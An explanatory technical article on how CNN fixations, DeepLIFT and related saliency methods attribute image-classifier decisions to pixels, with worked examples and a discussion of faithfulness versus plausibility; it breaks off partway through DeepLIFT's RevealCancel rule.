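# CNN fixations, DeepLIFT and Eigen-CAM: how far their saliency maps can be trusted

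## What a saliency map is and what would make one trustworthy

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an input image by its supposed importance to a neural network's output. Software usually draws it as a heatmap over the image, often with red for high scores and blue for low ones. People use these maps to debug image classifiers, look for hidden biases in training data, and decide whether to rely on a prediction. An attribution method is a procedure that produces these scores for a given input and trained network.

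CNN fixations, DeepLIFT and Eigen-CAM are attribution methods that build their maps from quite different numbers inside the network. Following one image through the network helps show which numbers each method uses.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the previous layer. For example, VGG-16, a network used in many saliency experiments, receives a photograph of a boat as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue.

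The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 3 × 3 pixels by 3 colours, that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's 27 weights by the 27 numbers in the image patch beneath it, sums the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is high where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel, and each number in the grid is an activation.

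The network then applies the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, which replaces every negative activation with zero. At intervals it also applies max pooling, which divides each feature map into 2 × 2 squares and keeps the largest number in each, halving the height and width. After four rounds of pooling, the 224 × 224 grid has shrunk to 14 × 14, with 512 channels. Later filters work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as parts of objects. Each cell of the 14 × 14 grid corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, though its activation depends on a much wider area.

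The last part of the network, the classifier head, turns the final feature maps into class scores. VGG-16 pools once more, flattens the resulting 7 × 7 × 512 activations into one list, and passes them through three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. ResNets have a shorter head, in which global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean and a single linear layer turns those means into class scores.

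Either way, the raw score $S_c$ for class $c$ is its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits to probabilities for visualisation, because the probability of "boat" can rise when the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same.

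### Gradients, CAM and Grad-CAM

The same paper made saliency maps from the gradient of the class score (the logit) with respect to the pixels. Near a given photograph, it approximates the score by a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at that photograph. One backward pass computes all of $w$. The map's value at each pixel is the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels.

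A bright pixel is therefore one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, points out that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off around that image.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to explain how this differs from the gradient alone. The capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000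 and the second supplied $10,000. Gradient times input attributes these same amounts to the two investments.

The products add up to the output in this linear example, but generally not in a deep network. The method also gives any input value of zero a score of zero, whatever the network does with it, so it implicitly compares the image with an all-zero one.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works higher up in the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks whose head is just global average pooling and one linear layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of pooled feature maps, so one can apply the weights before pooling instead of after:

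$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues write the pooled value as a sum, not a mean, so the cells of $M_c$ sum to the class score. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction on the head. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights $w_k^c$ with averaged gradients:

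$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit, $A^k$ the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ the number of cells in it. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how strongly, on average, the class score would respond to more activation in channel $k$. The ReLU then sets cells with a negative weighted sum to zero. For VGG-16 the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the photograph, so the map shows soft blobs. On networks that CAM can handle, the Grad-CAM weights equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) still calls Grad-CAM the most used tool for CNNs on images, and other methods are usually compared with it.

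### Dots, signed scores and a coarse heatmap

*CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) starts at the predicted label and traces strong supporting activations back, layer by layer, to the image. Its output is a set of dots, which a Gaussian blur can turn into a heatmap. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the image and on a neutral reference image, then divides the difference in output among the pixels, giving each a positive or negative score. *Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) plots the first principal component of the last convolutional layer's activations, which is the single combination of channels that captures the most variation. The output is a coarse heatmap like Grad-CAM's, but the calculation doesn't use a class score.

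All of these appear as marks on an object when laid over a photograph, so readers can be too quick to interpret them the same way.

### Where, what and why

People might want a saliency map to show at least three different things: where the object is, what the network's features respond to anywhere in the image and for any purpose, and what a particular class score depends on.

In the boat photograph, the object is the hull and the sail. The features may respond to the hull, the sail, the waves and a gull overhead, because a network with 1,000 classes needs filters for many kinds of things. The score for "boat" might depend on the sail alone. The head determines how much each channel counts toward each class, so a channel can be very active over the gull and have no influence on the "boat" score. Only the third question, about the class score, concerns the decision, so even a perfect answer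 to either of the others would not explain it.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a separate technique for each of two of these: one shows which stimuli excite a given feature map, and the other hides parts of the image and watches how the classifier's output changes. Other work mixes them. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, defined their map by the sensitivity of the class score, then wrote that the sensitive pixels can be expected to correspond to the object's location, and entered the maps in an object localisation contest. They recognised that a map might catch only the most discriminative part of an object, so they used colour segmentation to extend it to the rest.

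Muhammad and Yeasin distinguish methods that find salient features from methods that find the features responsible for a particular output. Their method, Eigen-CAM, stops its calculation before the classifier head, so it belongs to the first kind, yet they present its maps as visual explanations. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

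The question "what does the score depend on?" can be read in more than one way. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) distinguishes gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the score, from attribution in a narrower sense, which divides the score into contributions from the inputs.

### The boat and the water

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image classifier that recognised boats by the presence of water, trains by rails, and horses by a copyright watermark. It did well on its test photographs because the boats in them were on water, but it would fail on a boat sitting on a trailer.

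A correct map for this classifier would highlight the water and leave the boat dark. Most people would conclude that the attribution method had failed. A map that neatly outlined the hull would look much better to them, even though it would be false.

A saliency map is faithful if its scores match what the network's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to evaluate the two separately. They write about language models, but their argument also applies to saliency maps. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

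A saliency method can also be class-specific. If there is a person on the deck, a class-specific method gives one map for "boat" and another for "person". Other methods give the same map for both, so they can't separate the evidence for one from the evidence for the other. A class-specific method isn't necessarily faithful, because the two maps can both be wrong.

One way to check a strange-looking saliency map is to edit the part of the image it highlights and see whether the classifier's decision changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this for a horse classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The classifier was an older design based on Fisher vectors, not a CNN, and its heatmap for "horse" concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag significantly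 weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits, rather than the heatmap alone, established that the classifier relied on the tag.

A deep neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs hardly reacted to the missing tag, but it had its own shortcut of classifying aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. Manual inspection of its heatmaps had missed this, but an automated analysis that grouped the heatmaps into clusters found it.

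### Why there is no answer key

People can check whether a saliency map locates a boat by drawing a box around the boat, but nobody can draw a box around what a class score depends on. Human annotations don't help, because they record what a classifier ought to use rather than what it does use. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues add that it is hard to distinguish the network's errors from the attribution method's, and that viewers favour maps close to their own expectations.

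A natural way to find out which parts of an image matter to a network is to hide them and measure how the score changes. This produces real facts about the network, but not one correct map. When Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey squares of different sizes, they got different maps, and only the maps from the larger squares picked out the main subject. Removing one pixel of water may do nothing while removing a thousand together changes the answer, and it's unclear how much credit each pixel should then get.

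They also prove that for five methods, including gradient times input and the basic form of DeepLIFT, the scores correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels only if the network behaves linearly. One number per pixel has too few degrees of freedom to record how pixels interact. Even with full knowledge of the weights, a map of single-pixel scores for an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph has to leave something out, and different methods leave out different things.

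Trust therefore has to rest on indirect tests, each of which relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three such assumptions in the literature. If networks that make different predictions must use different reasoning, then scrambling a network's weights should change its maps. If similar images with similar outputs involve similar reasoning, their maps should be similar too. If some parts of an image matter more than others, and each part contributes independently, then deleting the top-scored parts should change the output. Researchers can also add the evidence to images themselves, so that they know what a map should highlight, but the images are then artificial.

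Such tests are better at exposing a bad method than at certifying a good one, because one counterexample refutes a general claim of faithfulness but no practical number of successes proves it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem for language models and notes that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They ask instead for a graded standard for judging whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

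## CNN fixations: tracing the predicted label back to pixels

CNN fixations works back from the predicted label through the weighted sums that produced it. At each layer, it identifies the earlier units that raised the activations of those already selected. Mopuri and colleagues published the method in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in May 2019. They named the resulting dots after the fixations of the human eye, though they call the analogy loose.

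The trace uses only the network's weights and the activations from one forward pass, so it needs no gradients or retraining. It consists mostly of looking up these values, and the rule for which ones to look up depends on the type of layer.

### The rule for each kind of layer

Unit $j$ in a fully connected layer computes $\sum_i w_{ji}a_i + b_j$, where $a_i$ is the activation of earlier unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight linking the two, and $b_j$ is the bias. The algorithm keeps every $i$ for which $w_{ji}a_i > 0$. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so these are the earlier units that are active and have a positive weight to $j$. The algorithm then does the same for each unit it has kept and collects the results in one list. In VGG-16, the trace goes from the label to a layer of 4,096 units, then to another 4,096, then to the 7 × 7 × 512 activations of the last pooling layer. Each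 entry on the list then has a channel, a row and a column.

Convolutional layers have a much stricter rule. In the later layers of VGG-16, a unit depends on a patch of 3 × 3 cells in each of 512 channels, or 4,608 activations. The algorithm multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the nine products within each channel, and keeps only the channel with the largest sum:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \sum_{x,y} w_k(x,y)\,a_k(x,y)$$

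In Mopuri and colleagues' experiments, the trace stays at the same row and column as it moves to channel $k^*$. This step therefore leads from each selected unit to exactly one earlier unit, and the trace branches only in the fully connected layers.

At a max pooling layer, the trace goes to the cell with the largest value, which loses nothing because that cell alone set the output. But Mopuri and colleagues give the same rule for pooling in general, and GoogLeNet and ResNet-101 average each final feature map instead of taking its maximum. Applying the rule there would trace a mean over 49 cells back to only the highest one.

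GoogLeNet consists of Inception modules, which run several filters of different sizes in parallel branches and stack the outputs. Each output channel comes from one branch, so the trace follows that branch. A ResNet consists of residual blocks, which add the block's input, which a skip connection carries over unchanged, to the output of a few convolutional layers. The trace compares the two values at the selected location and follows the larger one. ResNet-101 has 33 of these blocks, so a single path can involve 33 such choices.

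When the trace reaches the image, the algorithm ignores which colour channel it has landed in and marks the pixel.

For VGG-16, these rules tightly limit where a dot can land. The convolutions never move the trace sideways, and each of the five pooling layers sends it to one of four cells. A trace from one cell of the 7 × 7 grid therefore ends at one of the $4^5 = 1{,}024$ pixels in the 32 × 32 block directly under that cell. This means the fully connected layers determine which blocks get dots, and the convolutional layers only affect where in a block the dots fall. The dots stay inside the block even though the cell's activation depends on a much wider area of the photograph.

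### A worked example

Suppose four units feed the score for "boat" in a tiny network with no biases:

| Earlier unit | Activation | Weight to "boat" | Product | Does the trace keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | No |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | No |

The score is 0.8. The trace keeps units 1 and 2 and treats them equally from then on, although unit 1 contributed fifteen times as much. Unit 3 was the most active of the four and cancelled three-quarters of the support for "boat", but it does not appear on the map.

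Now suppose unit 1 is the maximum of a 2 × 2 square with 0.5 and 2.0 in the top row and 1.9 and 0.1 in the bottom row. The trace goes to the top right cell, whose value of 2.0 came from a convolution over three earlier channels that contributed 5.1, 5.0 and −8.1. The trace continues only from the channel that contributed 5.1. It drops the channel that contributed 5.0 and the one that contributed −8.1, which cancelled most of the two positive contributions.

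Suppose the cell to the left contributed 4.6 of the winning channel's 5.1 (an activation of 2.3 times a weight of 2.0) and the middle cell contributed 0.5 (0.5 times 1.0). The trace stays in the middle, even though the cell to the left supplied 90% of the total.

Unit 2 goes through the same steps. If the two paths end at different pixels, the finished map has two equal dots, one for a contribution of 3.0 and one for 0.2.

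### What the trace leaves out

The omissions in this example follow from the rules. CNN fixations doesn't show evidence against the label, so its map doesn't distinguish a confident "boat" prediction from a narrow one made despite strong counter-evidence. It also doesn't record how much a unit contributed once that unit has passed the test. Finally, it turns near-ties into all-or-nothing choices, so a tiny change in an activation can send a path through a different channel.

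The trace also ignores biases. A convolutional unit can be active because of a large positive bias even when every channel contributes a negative amount. The rule still picks the channel with the highest sum, here the least negative one, and the trace continues through it even though that channel lowered the unit's activation.

Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge that the trace treats supporting units alike, regardless of how much each contributes. They argue that the density of the dots captures importance, because a region with more evidence gets more dots. This is partly right, but density counts the paths that end in a region, and many weak paths can outnumber a few strong ones. Their printed algorithm for convolutional layers also removes repeats from the list, so if ten paths meet at one unit, only one continues.

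Gandikota and Mishra (2018), in *How you see me*, developed a nearly identical method for VGG-19, inspired by the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations. The Viterbi algorithm stores, for each state, the score of the best complete path leading to it, so following the stored pointers back gives the best path overall. A CNN's activation is instead a sum over all the paths leading to it, so choosing the largest contributor at each layer doesn't guarantee that the finished path is the strongest one, or even a strong one.

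*Per-Pixel Feedback for improving Semantic Segmentation* (Ganeshan, 2017) includes measurements that indicate how much a single winner leaves out. Ganeshan worked with the same laboratory and extended the method to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of the whole image. His version keeps the top $K$ inputs to each selected unit. To choose $K$, he examined more than 200,000 selected points from five images and found that capturing half of a unit's activation took roughly 15 inputs. Keeping that many would produce up to $15^m$ dots after $m$ layers from each starting point, which was far too many to compute, so he used a smaller $K$ that grew where the resolution increased between layers.

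Fifteen inputs is few for a unit that has thousands, which gives some support to the idea that a few strong activations contribute much of a unit's output. But even those 15 account for only half, and a single channel will often account for much less. The comparison is loose, because Ganeshan counted individual inputs, while Mopuri and colleagues select a whole channel before picking a location in it.

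### Staying put or moving to the strongest cell

In the algorithm Mopuri and colleagues printed, the convolution step moves to the location of the strongest activation within the winning channel, but in their experiments it keeps the location it already had. In the worked example, the printed version would put the dot one cell to the left.

Mopuri and colleagues say they tried both and found no significant difference. Ganeshan found one in his segmentation network, which uses "atrous" convolutions. The filters in these convolutions have gaps between their cells, so they cover a wider area. On 1,449 validation images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard segmentation dataset, he compared three versions: one that never let the trace move at a convolution, one that always did, and one that did so only at ordinary convolutions. The version that always let the trace move put more dots outside the object.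 Ganeshan took this as a sign that the strongest activations came from beyond the object's edge.

If he was right, the version with more dots outside the object may have been more faithful. He still preferred the version that moved only at ordinary convolutions because it looked more plausible: its dots seemed to follow the object's inner edges instead of landing on random edges elsewhere. Keeping the location fixed in a classifier carries a similar risk, because it can make a map tidier by ignoring where in the patch the evidence was.

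Gandikota and Mishra describe their variant as keeping the top $n$ units in a fully connected layer, but their algorithm keeps every unit that passes a positivity test. The test also adds the bias to each product, so read literally, a positive bias would let through inactive units. They observed that their maps covered some background as well as the object.

### How much of the label gets through

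The first step back from the label is clearly class-specific, because "boat" and "gull" have different weights and so select different units. The step through the next fully connected layer is less clearly class-specific. There, the algorithm keeps an earlier unit if it has a positive link to *any* unit already selected, and this condition gets easier to meet as more units are selected.

A rough calculation, which is not from Mopuri and colleagues, shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose the trace has selected $m$ units, and each active unit in the layer before has an even, independent chance of a positive weight to each of them. An active unit then drops out only if none of its $m$ weights is positive:

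$$P(\text{dropped}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

Half of the active units drop out with one selected unit, 12.5% with three, and about 0.1% with ten. VGG-16 has 4,096 units in each of the layers concerned. If one in twenty were active and half of those supported the label, $m$ would be about 100, and the trace would keep practically every active unit in the layer before, whatever the label. If positive weights are rarer, the same thing happens at a larger $m$. When the chance of a positive weight is one in five, about 11% of active units drop out at $m = 10$, but only about 1 in 70,000 at $m = 50$.

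In that case, the dots from VGG-16 would mostly show where the last feature maps were active for any reason, including on the gull above the boat, and no longer what supported "boat" in particular.

Trained weights are not independent, though. The units that support "boat" may have similar inputs, and an earlier unit that responds to gulls may have negative weights to nearly all of them. If all the selected units had the same pattern of positive and negative weights, half of the active units would still drop out, however large $m$ was. The true figure for VGG-16 probably lies between this extreme and full independence, but we can't calculate it from the formula.

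This calculation follows the printed rule and has not been checked by running the released code. A test with that code could settle the question by tracing two different labels on the same photograph and comparing the lists after each layer. *Code for the paper CNN fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu) provides demos for AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-101. GoogLeNet and ResNet-101 have only one fully connected layer, so they avoid this kind of fading.

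The answer also depends on whether the code keeps every positive contributor. Ganeshan describes both the original method and his extension as keeping the top $K$ contributors at each fully connected layer. With $K = 5$, the three steps in VGG-16 would select at most 5, 25 and then 125 units, each a leading contributor to the unit above it. The selected units could then depend much more on the predicted label than if every positive contributor were kept.

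Two other results are at least compatible with fading. Mopuri and colleagues report that the dots still fall on meaningful parts of the image when a VGG-16 has random weights, and that they stay on the object when faint noise changes the predicted label.

### From dots to boxes and heatmaps

Mopuri and colleagues state that their method traces evidence back to the image without hyper-parameters, which are settings that someone has to choose. This is defensible for the tracing alone, although keeping one channel instead of five is also a choice. The tracing produces only dots, so to draw a bounding box around the object, they first remove outliers, using two settings that they tuned on held-out images.

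A dot is kept if at least 5% of all the dots lie within a circle around it. The circle's radius is 9% to 11% of the image's diagonal, depending on the network, which is about 29 to 35 pixels on a 224 × 224 image. If a trace leaves 400 dots, a dot is kept only if its circle contains about 20. The box then encloses the remaining dots.

Removing outliers makes sense for finding an object, since objects are usually compact. It is riskier for explaining a decision, because it could discard a real but isolated clue as noise. The source tag in the corner of the horse photographs, for example, would stay in the box only if enough dots landed on or near it. Ganeshan also removed outliers before drawing his heatmaps, so the problem affects them too.

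A Gaussian blur turns the dots into a heatmap by spreading each one into a soft spot and adding the spots together. Gandikota and Mishra chose the width of the blur, and the threshold for turning the heatmap into a region, by trying several values. A wide blur can merge scattered dots into one convincing blob over an object, so it's worth looking at the dots before interpreting the heatmap.

### The case for the method

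CNN fixations works on trained networks as they are, whereas CAM needs a particular kind of classifier head. Mopuri and colleagues applied it to four quite different architectures, and it did consistently well at drawing boxes around objects. Muhammad and Yeasin object that it takes many operations to store the important activations in every layer. This does add some work, but only a modest amount, because the forward pass computes those activations anyway.

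CNN fixations also offers finer resolution than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM stretches a 14 × 14 grid over the photograph, while CNN fixations marks individual pixels, so its dots can follow a thin outline that a coarse heatmap would blur. However, in VGG-16 the exact position of each dot depends on five pooling steps, each of which picks the largest value in a 2 × 2 square. A dot on a particular pixel is not evidence that changing this pixel would change the score.

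Mopuri and colleagues also tested the method on sketches, using an AlexNet fine-tuned to recognise 160 sketch categories. They found that the maps highlighted all the edges in a drawing. This shows that the trace works on sparse images, but it's a weak test of whether the map picks out the right evidence, because a sketch contains little apart from its edges.

They then applied the method to Show and Tell, a captioning system that combines a CNN with an LSTM, a type of network that produces one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. The trace starts at the largest number in the final memory state and goes back through the LSTM's four internal gates, using a rule like the one for fully connected layers. It repeats this for each earlier word until it reaches the CNN, producing one map for the whole caption. In their examples, the map covers the objects that the caption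 mentions, but they don't report how often this happens.

The method appears to have had no published use or re-evaluation since the start of 2025. A third-party version, *CNN Fixations PyTorch*, includes an example on handwritten digits.

Some of the evidence for CNN fixations comes from ImageNet validation images that VGG-16 misclassified. Mopuri and colleagues picked several that contained more than one object. In each, the official label was for one object, but VGG-16 predicted another that was also present, such as a loafer or a macaque. The maps highlighted the predicted object. They concluded that the labels were ambiguous and suggested using such maps to improve them.

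These examples count against the idea that class information fades completely in VGG-16. If it did, the dots should have covered whatever the last feature maps responded to, probably including the labelled object. But there are only a few examples, and the network may have named the object that its features responded to most strongly. A stronger test would trace both labels on the same photograph and check that the dots moved from one object to the other. Even that would only show that the trace can find the macaque, and wouldn't identify which parts of the macaque the score depended on.

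Muhammad and Yeasin instead see the method's handling of misclassified photographs as a weakness. They argue that any method that traces back from the output implicitly relies on the network being perfectly accurate, and gives wrong or distorted maps when the label is wrong. In one of their examples, VGG-16 classified a photograph as "dogsled" with a probability of 54%, and gave "collie" 13%. They fault CNN fixations and Grad-CAM for failing to pick out the collie.

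This criticism makes sense if the aim is to find the dog, but it is mistaken if the aim is to explain the prediction. The network predicted "dogsled", so a faithful map should show whatever led to that prediction, whether or not it was a collie. A map that looks wrong may be what someone needs to understand a mistake. The trace assumes only that the strongest supporting activations are a good guide to why the network predicted the label, not that the label is correct.

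## DeepLIFT: sharing out the change from a reference image

CNN fixations checks whether a unit supported the label but discards the amount of support, whereas DeepLIFT keeps the amounts, including negative ones. DeepLIFT divides the change in the class score from the reference image to the photograph among the pixels. If the "boat" score is 12 for the photograph and 2 for the reference, the pixel scores must add up to 10. A positive pixel score means that the pixel raised the "boat" score relative to the reference, a negative one means that it lowered the score, and one near zero means that it made little difference.

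*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described an early version of DeepLIFT. The 2017 paper added a rule that treats positive and negative evidence separately. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepLIFT among the methods widely used to interpret predictions in healthcare, finance and climate modelling.

### Contributions and multipliers

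Let $t$ be the score to explain and $t^0$ its value on the reference image. The difference-from-reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. Every pixel and every unit inside the network has a difference-from-reference too, because the forward pass on the reference image gives each unit a reference activation. DeepLIFT assigns each input $x_i$ a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$, and the contributions must satisfy a condition that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta:

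$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

This fixes the total but not how the pixels split it. A map that gave all 10 points to one corner pixel would satisfy the condition. The split comes from separate rules for each kind of layer, which DeepLIFT combines by means of multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the input's own difference-from-reference:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

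It resembles a gradient, except that it measures the slope between two points instead of the slope at one point. Multipliers also have a chain rule. If the units $y_j$ lie between the pixel $x_i$ and the score $t$, then

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}$$

Suppose a pixel has multipliers of 2 and −1 to two hidden units, and those units have multipliers of 0.5 and 3 to the "boat" score. The pixel's multiplier to the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −2. If the pixel is 0.4 brighter in the photograph than in the reference, it contributes −2 × 0.4 = −0.8 to the change in the score. One backward pass computes the multipliers for every pixel, so DeepLIFT takes nearly as little computation as a gradient map.

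DeepLIFT gives a colour pixel three scores, one for each colour channel. For their 2016 pictures, Shrikumar and colleagues added these scores and displayed only the positive totals. The pictures omit the evidence against the class, even though DeepLIFT computed it.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers fully connected and convolutional layers, but not the ReLUs that follow them. A weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ changes by $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, because the bias $b$ is the same in both runs and cancels. Input $i$ therefore contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, and its multiplier is the weight $w_i$.

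In the four-unit example used for CNN fixations, the products of activation and weight were 3.0, 0.2, −2.4 and 0. If all four units have reference activations of zero, these products are also their DeepLIFT contributions, so the map would keep both the fifteenfold gap between units 1 and 2 and the counter-evidence from unit 3. Unit 4 has a weight of 2.0 and an activation of 0 on the photograph. If its activation on the reference is 1.0 instead, it contributes 2.0 × (0 − 1.0) = −2.0. Unlike CNN fixations, DeepLIFT can therefore count the absence of a feature as evidence.

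The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, such as the ReLU. Since there is only one input $x$, it has to account for the whole change in the output $y$, and its multiplier is

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

The rule scales everything that contributed to $x$ by this same factor. When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the rule uses the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

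Shrikumar and colleagues designed the rule to fix two problems with gradients. One of them is saturation. Consider a small network that computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

For inputs of zero or more, the output rises until the two inputs add up to 1, then stays at 1. A "boat" score might behave like this if either of two sails were enough to identify a boat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient for each is 0, and setting just one of them to 0 doesn't change the output.

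Against a reference of zeros, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, and each input accounts for half of that change, or −1. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5. Each input therefore contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 to the ReLU's output, and 0.5 to $y$ after the final minus sign. The two contributions to $y$ add up to 1, which is how much $y$ rose.

The 0.5 is one sail's share of the two sails' combined effect, not the effect of removing that sail alone, which is zero.

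The other problem is thresholds. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs 2 when $x = 12$. The gradient there is 1, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 12, which leaves out the bias's contribution of −10. DeepLIFT instead compares the unit with its state at a reference of $x = 0$. The input has changed by 12 and the output by 2, so the multiplier is 1/6 and $x$ gets a score of 2.

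Gradient times input also jumps at the threshold. It is 0 when $x$ is 9.99 and 10.01 when $x$ is 10.01, although the output barely changes. DeepLIFT's score goes from 0 to 0.01.

### When Rescale is only gradient times input

Rescale offers no improvement in a ReLU network with no biases when the reference is all zeros (Gupta and Arora, 2019, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*).

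Without biases, an input of zeros makes every activation in the network zero, so each difference-from-reference is the activation itself. The Rescale multiplier of a ReLU becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)/x$, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, the same as the ReLU's gradient. Since the multipliers at every step are ordinary gradients, a pixel's final score is its value times the gradient.

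Gupta and Arora also prove that the scores then add up to the logit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by $\lambda$ multiplies each logit by $\lambda$, so $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

Most trained networks have biases, and Shrikumar and colleagues credit these biases for DeepLIFT's better results in 2016. It is less clear how much biases matter in a large image classifier. Gupta and Arora compared the logits of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, with the sums of the gradient-times-input scores on one randomly chosen photograph. The relationship was roughly linear even though VGG-19 has biases. But this comparison covers only the totals, and DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input could still give individual pixels quite different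 scores.

### When inputs cancel: the RevealCancel rule

Rescale can miss an input that matters because of how it interacts with another. Suppose a network needs both a hull and a sail, and its score is the smaller of the two signals, $\min(i_1, i_2)$. It can compute this as

$$o = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

With $i_1 = 3$, $i_2 = 2$ and a reference of zeros, the ReLU receives 3 − 2 = 1 and outputs 1, so its multiplier is 1. $i_1$ contributes 3 to this output and $i_2$ contributes −2. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from $i_1$, so the final contributions are 3 − 3 = 0 for $i_1$ and 0 − (−2) = 2 for $i_2$. Rescale therefore gives the hull ($i_1$) a contribution of zero, even though the score would drop from 2 to 0 without it.

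The RevealCancel rule separates the changes that raised the ReLU's input, $\Delta x^+$, from those that lowered it, $\Delta x^-$. It measures the effect of the positive part in two situations, before and after adding the negative part, and takes the average:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\big]$$

The formula for the negative part swaps the two:

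$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-)-f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^++\Delta x^-)-f(x^0+\Delta x^+)\big]$$

Each part then has a multiplier of its own, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ or $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$.

In the example, $\Delta x^+ = 3$ and $\Delta x^- = -2$. Adding the 3 first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it after the −2 raises the output by 1, so the average is $\Delta y^+ = 2$. Adding the −2 first changes nothing, and adding it after the 3 lowers the output by 2, so the average is $\Delta y^- = -1$. Because the ReLU's output is subtracted from $i_1$, the contribution of $i_1$ is 3 − 2 = 1 and that of $i_2$ is 0 − (−1) = 1.

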